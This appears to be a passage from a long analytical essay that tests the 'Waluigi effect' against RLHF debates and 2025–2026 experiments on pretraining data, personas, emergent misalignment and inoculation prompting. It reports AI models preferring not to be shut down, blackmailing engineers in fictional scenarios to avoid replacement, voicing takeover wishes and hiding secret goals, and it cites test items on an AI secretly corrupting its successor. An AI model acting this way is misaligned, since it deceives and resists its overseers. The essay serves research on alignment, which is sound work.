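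Rarity matters less than it seems to. Consider a chatbot that is either good or bad, and let *a* be the chance per token that it turns bad and *b* the chance per token that it turns back. In the long run the turns in each direction must balance, so if *w* is the share of the text written in the bad state, then *a*(1 − *w*) = *bw*, which gives

*w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The table uses Shlomi's 1 in 2,050 for *a*.

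| Chance of turning back, per token | Average length of a bad spell | Long-run share of bad text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Endless | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 tokens | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 tokens | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 tokens | 5% |

Only the first row is Nardo's conjecture. If chatbots return to normal much more often per token than they turn bad, only a small share of their text is bad. That share can still do harm, but an occasional bad spell is an ordinary reliability problem, and a developer can reduce it by ending the conversation or starting a new one.

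### Whether RLHF makes waluigis worse

Nardo's case against RLHF rests on the claim that training for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out, not on the turn being permanent. Nardo gives three reasons for concluding that RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to the problem of aligning AI and is probably making a catastrophe more likely.

One argument is that RLHF selects for deceptive waluigis as well as luigis. A waluigi that secretly likes croissants and is hiding from the breakfast police will give anti-croissant answers when an evaluator asks, because confessing would be out of character. It therefore earns the same scores as the luigi.

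The commenter cfoster0 called this the weakest part of the post, arguing that training doesn't strengthen a character just because it would have scored well. The character has to shape replies that the evaluators actually grade, and gain more from the grades than the luigi does. Otherwise one could worry equally about a character who imitates a luigi for a while and then starts to "rant about toaster ovens". That character would also pass every test, but nobody expects RLHF to produce it. cfoster0 asked what causal path would strengthen the deceptive characters in particular.

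Nardo responded with a thought experiment in which a chatbot begins as a population of 1,000 characters and RLHF removes the ones that behave badly. If, to use invented numbers, 600 of the characters are sincerely good, 300 are openly bad and 100 are bad but pretending to be good, training removes the 300. The share of all bad characters then falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. The pretenders' share rises from 10 per cent to 14 per cent, which seems to support Nardo. But although RLHF fails to remove the pretenders in this example, it doesn't help them against the luigi, because there are still six sincere characters for every pretender.

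Hubinger restated the worry more sympathetically, arguing roughly that training favours any character that behaves well during training, whether it is good or only acting. Good scores therefore don't prove good character. This claim is much weaker than Nardo's, because it doesn't imply that training makes anything worse, and it would apply to any method that judges a model only by its output.

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, objected on the basis of gradients, the calculated adjustments that training makes to a model's internal numbers. RLHF adjusts the numbers that produce all the characters, rather than picking from a fixed set of them, and the adjustments make low-scoring replies less probable. One would normally expect that to weaken a bad character, whether or not the model was playing it at the time.

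*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) showed that this expectation can fail. It described a set-up in which a small language model saw certain passwords only in examples that trained it not to produce them. The model still learned to produce them slightly more often than chance. So a model can learn something from text it is only trained not to produce, which is at least the kind of path cfoster0 had asked for. However, the effect was small and required a set-up designed to produce it, and learning a password is very different from acquiring a hidden personality.

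Nardo's second piece of evidence was an experiment. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used language models to write many test questions, then gave them to models of different sizes with different amounts of RLHF. Some models gave answers that expressed a preference not to be shut down. Others gave answers that expressed a willingness to give up a short-term gain for a larger one later, or to coordinate with other AI systems. According to the summary that Nardo quotes, most of these tendencies grew with model size and the number of RLHF steps. Nardo took this as confirmation, and later told cfoster0 that the paper showed that RLHF made characters more deceptive.

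These results count against the idea that RLHF only ever improves a model, but they are weak evidence for waluigis. A model that says, when asked directly, that it would rather not be shut down is not hiding anything. It answers as the trained assistant, in its usual manner, without switching to another character. Wanting to continue is also not obviously the opposite of being helpful, since an assistant that is switched off cannot help anyone. To support Nardo's claim, an experiment would have to train a model towards a trait and compare how easily the opposite trait appears before and after training.

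cfoster0 saw a further difficulty in using Bing as an example. Many people on LessWrong believed that its chatbot ran on a larger model with less RLHF than ChatGPT had received, or with none. If so, its behaviour was hardly a sign that RLHF does harm. It might have behaved badly because it was closer to a pure simulator.

Nardo's last piece of evidence was mode collapse, in which a model loses variety and keeps falling into the same few outputs. Janus had reported signs of it in some of OpenAI's models, and Nardo suggested that RLHF makes all attractors, including waluigis, easier to fall into and harder to leave. But as cfoster0 pointed out, OpenAI had not trained the models in Janus's report with RLHF. Nardo was also unsure how similar the two phenomena were, and had included the point only for completeness. Even a confirmed link would have been ambiguous evidence, since a chatbot could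 just as well get stuck being bland and polite.

Nardo also counted successful jailbreaks as evidence, but a jailbreak shows only that a user can still get forbidden text out of a chatbot, not that training made it easier to get. Critics in the comments had a simpler explanation for why trained chatbots seem prone to villainy. They argued that training had made bad behaviour rarer, so people noticed it more. Newspapers report it when a search engine insults a customer, but not when a base model continues an angry dialogue with more anger, as it readily will. Testing this explanation against Nardo's would require counting how often the same prompts bring out the same bad behaviour before and after training, and in March 2023 neither side had those counts.

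### How the term spread

The name spread more widely than the argument behind it. By July 2023, LessWrong's reference page on the effect, last edited by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defined it as the ease with which a prompt can switch a chatbot from one personality to the opposite one. The definition does not require that training made the switch easy or that the switch is permanent. It covers a liberal who declares himself a conservative as well as a hero who declares himself a villain. Byrnes also noted that the person chatting often wants the reversal and encourages it.

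Newspapers and magazines used the term even more loosely. *Will A.I. go rogue like Waluigi from Mario Bros* (Bove, 2023), published in *Fortune* in May, described systems that "go rogue" and blurt out the opposite of what users wanted, even when their training data seemed harmless. The article acknowledged that users had pushed for this behavior in most cases so far. But its examples of "Waluigi traps" included blatant lies, threats and attempts to convince users that they were wrong, whether or not anyone had trained the system for the opposite trait. Used this way, the term covers almost any unpleasant chatbot failure.

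## What experiments of 2025 and 2026 show about characters in training data

Some readers of *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposed remedies and tests in the comments. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that training on text about steady, helpful assistants would remove most of the problem. Another reader asked whether developers could leave fiction out of the training data. Nardo doubted that removing villains would help, because real life has waluigis too. Jeff Kaufman suggested checking whether a trained chatbot is more waluigi-like than its base model. Arthur Conmy wanted Nardo to register predictions before anyone ran such a comparison.

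Testing either Kulveit's idea or the filtering idea requires training language models on different text and comparing them. By 2026 a small research group could afford to do this.

### Adding good characters and removing bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several models from scratch, at about $35,000 each, that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading chatbots have. The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out about 9 per cent of the text, removing most discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes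 choice and behaves either badly or well. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, meaning those in which the AI acts against its developers' wishes or interests.

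| Text about AI in training | Base model, matching questions | Base model, other questions | After post-training, matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Extra misaligned AIs, throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Extra misaligned AIs, only at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Extra aligned AIs, throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Extra aligned AIs, only at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

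Kulveit was right on these questions. Adding good examples removed four-fifths of the misaligned answers, while filtering removed less than a third. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less because the filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AI in high-stakes situations. Their good examples often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and then rejects it. The filter left in human villains, so the experiment does not test removing fiction or villains in general.

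The success of these examples is hard to reconcile with Nardo's argument about rules. If mentioning a forbidden act suggests that somebody will commit it, then thousands of documents about AIs tempted to deceive their developers should have produced more deception. The documents may have avoided this because they show what happens next, which a rule leaves the reader to guess.

Two other kinds of stories about good characters worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers rewrote old novels, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and wrote stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name. Most of the text in the novels is plot and scenery, and their AIs seldom face anything like the test questions. The result weakens the case for Kulveit's remedy as he described it, since his proposal is closer to the steadfast companion than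 to an AI that refuses to corrupt its successor.

Some of the effect survived post-training, in which every model learned from the same set of about two million example conversations and then from pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards, the model with good examples throughout gave misaligned answers 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the figures were 9 and 34 per cent.

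After post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout its training did better than the ordinary model, with a result of 27 per cent. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to a behaviour may help later training remove it. However, the same kind of text did lasting damage when it came only at the end of base training. The researchers could train each model only once, so I would not rely much on the 27 per cent figure.

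These results support the claim that characters in training text shape a model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that training for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out, because the questions measure what a model does by default, not what a determined user can get it to do. Each question is also asked separately, so the test could not detect a permanent change of character.

### How far the effect reaches

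The synthetic documents closely resemble the test, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined what happens on tests that resemble them less. Its authors include Tomek Korbak, who had disputed in 2023 that the turn to a waluigi is permanent. They used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AIs, a second on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety training, which might have hidden the differences between them.

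On Tice's own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the order mostly disappeared. The model trained on text about good AIs did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the one trained on text about bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models had to carry out tasks, some of which invited cheating or secret rule-breaking, their average scores did not differ significantly.

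Both copies with extra documents did at least as well in conversation as the copy without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment might make the subject more salient to a model, whichever way the AI in them behaves. If so, the topic of the text matters more than the character in it. The study tests only the claim that characters in training text shape behaviour, and it limits that claim considerably. A few hundred million tokens about fictional AIs changed the answers to questions about similar fictional AIs but had little other lasting effect. The study does not show what a different kind of document would do.

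Anthropic had better results with other documents. In 2025 it reported that, in fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

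Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to the newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the behaviour came from the pre-trained model and not from faulty rewards, because the chat-based RLHF data did not cover models that act through software tools. This explanation differs from Nardo's claim that RLHF makes waluigis worse.

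However, the success of the stories doesn't prove the diagnosis, because good stories could improve a model whose bad behaviour had some other cause. Tice's filtering experiment is better evidence about the cause, because removing the suspect text reduced misaligned answers.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory that would explain such results. They start from much the same premise as Nardo and credit Janus, among others. In their theory, a base model learns to write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

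Nardo's formula described how a prompt changes the weights of characters. Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to training, which is the step Nardo needed to get from base models to chatbots. Their evidence includes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies, but when told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

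Another piece of evidence comes from a test in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded that goal, so the model seems to have taken it from a familiar character. This suggests where a villain's details come from, but it doesn't show that the model was already playing a villain, because the researchers introduced the idea of a secret goal.

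Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or secrecy. The same patterns occur when a model reads about people with those traits and when the Assistant displays them, and artificially strengthening a pattern brings out the behaviour. This kind of evidence was missing in 2023, when Nardo could not say what made one description of the characters better than another. It shows that models represent traits, but leaves open whether they represent a complete second character who waits behind the Assistant.

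Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. The possible views range from the network being a neutral engine, with all the goals belonging to the character, to the network having alien goals of its own and using the Assistant as a mask. They warn that researchers may find the patterns inherited from the base model easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. They also expect that much longer post-training could make chatbots less like characters.

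The theory doesn't predict that a good character will turn into its opposite, but it allows for something similar. Marks and colleagues mention that a model might be writing a whole story and not just a character, and that the story might resemble *Breaking Bad*, the television series in which a mild chemistry teacher becomes a drug lord. They give no example of this happening.

Their other suggestion is closer to the Waluigi effect. If a developer trains a chatbot to deny that it has any moral status, the model may treat the denials as evidence of a character who believes otherwise and has been forced to lie. Such a character might resent the developer. Janus reasoned the same way about Bing's hidden rules, though those were in the prompt rather than the training data. This reasoning applies only when the training examples fit a liar better than a sincere character. A developer who trains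 a chatbot to give correct and courteous answers has much less reason to worry, since courteous people often give such answers.

### The assistant's opposite or a stock villain

The best-known evidence for the theory is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

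The experimenters trained the model towards bad behaviour and got more bad behaviour, whereas the Waluigi effect is supposed to follow training for good behaviour. The result still resembles a waluigi, because a polite assistant became a would-be tyrant after a little training in writing insecure code. Emergent misalignment would be evidence for the Waluigi effect if insecure code were shown to corrupt a well-trained chatbot more easily than it corrupts a base model.

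The experiment is more useful for investigating what kind of character the bad one is. Nardo's argument from short descriptions implies that the waluigi is the luigi with its traits reversed. A stock villain, by contrast, would be a ready-made type from the training text and would look much the same whichever assistant it replaced.

The evidence fits a stock villain better than an inverted assistant. Marks and colleagues recount that researchers found a pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. A separate study broke an "evil" pattern down into parts that included insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. Those parts describe a recognisable sort of person, but reversing a helpful assistant's traits one at a time would not produce conspiracy theories.

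In a related experiment with no villain, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to say that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century. This can be explained without appealing to opposite characters, because the old names are evidence of an author from that period, just as insecure code is evidence of a malicious or careless one.

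Researchers have roughly measured what lies opposite the Assistant. They found a direction in the activity of several models with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. When they pushed the models toward the other end, the models no longer seemed to identify as AI assistants. Emotional conversations could also move the models somewhat in that direction. The far end therefore holds characters who aren't assistants, though they aren't necessarily all wicked.

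A training method called inoculation prompting further supports this reading. The developer keeps the insecure code but changes the user's message to ask for it, and the trained model does not become broadly malicious. If any bad act could release a reversed assistant, the same code should have released it in both cases. The request changes what the code implies about its author, since writing insecure code on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

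Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can target a single trait. They trained models on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for capitals, the model learned to write Spanish in ordinary letters, and when it asked for Spanish, the model learned to write English in capitals, though neither kind of reply appeared in the training data. They speculate that a model learns only from what it did not already predict, so a trait that the prompt has requested leaves little to learn.

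One commenter on Nardo's post had proposed a way for training to create a true opposite. Suppose part of a network produces good behaviour when some internal quantity is positive and bad behaviour when it is negative. If the quantity is always positive during RLHF, training could strengthen the whole mechanism without correcting its negative side, and an unusual prompt might later flip the sign. The commenter found neurons in a small GPT-2 model that normally take only slightly negative values but become positive with a suitable prompt. The commenter also trained a program to balance a pole, and it became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its usual value. But as somebody replied, this was not the opposite of competence, since a true waluigi would knock the pole over on purpose.

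### When a stronger luigi requires a stronger waluigi

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) prove a theorem they call "Waluigi emergence", which might seem to offer better support for the claim that training for a trait strengthens its opposite. Their paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, first circulated in September 2025.

They describe a model as a combination of components, each with its own probabilities for what happens next. Simulator theory averages the probabilities of its characters, but Lee and colleagues multiply them, after raising each to the power of its weight:

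P(*o*) ∝ P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^βₙ

Here *o* is an outcome, such as the next token, and the weights β add up to one. A component counts as opposed to the luigi if it tends to give high probability to outcomes to which the luigi gives low probability, and vice versa. More exactly, the covariance between the logarithms of their probabilities is negative.

If the luigi's weight rises by a fixed amount, but the model's overall probabilities must change by less than that increase would cause on its own, then other components have to offset part of its effect. Either a component opposed to the luigi gains weight, or one on the luigi's side loses some.

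As a hypothetical example, suppose that every reply is either polite or rude, and that the luigi is polite four times out of five, the waluigi is rude four times out of five, and a neutral component is equally likely to produce either.

| Change | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral weight | Chance of a polite reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Luigi takes 0.1 from the waluigi | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57% |
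| Luigi takes 0.1 from the neutral component | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 53% |
| Luigi gains 0.1, with politeness held at 50% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |

The waluigi grows only when the model has to stay as rude as it was before, which is an odd requirement for training meant to make the model more polite. Lee and colleagues have in mind the penalty that RLHF often includes for moving too far from the original model. But a developer can satisfy such a penalty by strengthening the luigi less, without strengthening the waluigi.

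Lee and colleagues also state a special case in which the waluigi is the only opposed component and no other component loses weight. They conclude that the waluigi must then gain weight if the overall change is small enough. But those conditions can't all hold, because the weights add up to one. If the luigi gains weight and no other component loses any, the waluigi must lose some. Both changes then push the model towards politeness, and the overall change is too large for the theorem to apply. For the luigi and the waluigi to both gain weight, a neutral component must lose it, as in the last row of the table.

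Even then, a stronger waluigi doesn't imply that a chatbot will turn bad. In the last row the waluigi is stronger but the replies are exactly as polite as before, because its extra weight only offsets the luigi's. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names and that the components need not match anything identifiable inside a real network. They also prove that any set of probabilities can be split into any number of different components. The same model can therefore be split in many ways, some with a waluigi and some without, which is the same problem Nardo's account had with counting characters.

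According to a companion theorem, bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone, for the same limit on overall change. The theorem does not explain why Tice's model that read about bad AIs throughout its training did fairly well while the models that read such text only at the end did badly, so the first model is not a clear example of this remedy.

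### Trained chatbots and their base models

Some of the same experiments allow a rough version of Kaufman's comparison. When the prompt described the model as an AI, Tice's ordinary model gave misaligned answers 45 per cent of the time before post-training and 41 per cent after. The model with extra good examples got slightly worse, going from 9 per cent to 12. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data, since the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests from users and not with AIs that deceive or seek power. Such a small increase looks more like forgetting than a switch to a villainous character.

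Marks and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model by having each complete a user's message that offered the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The trained model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 such messages, it favoured the coin result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model typically gave both results about even odds. Training the Assistant to have a good character thus shifted the model in the same direction even when it was writing the user's message.

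Neither comparison includes a strong attempt to bring out the opposite character, and Nardo's claim is about how easily a user can do that. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) comes closer, because it measures how much a persona changes a model's answers at different stages of training. The effects generally kept their direction during training, but their strength changed unevenly. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. These results are compatible with a waluigi effect for some traits, but an effect for every trait would require a much more regular pattern.
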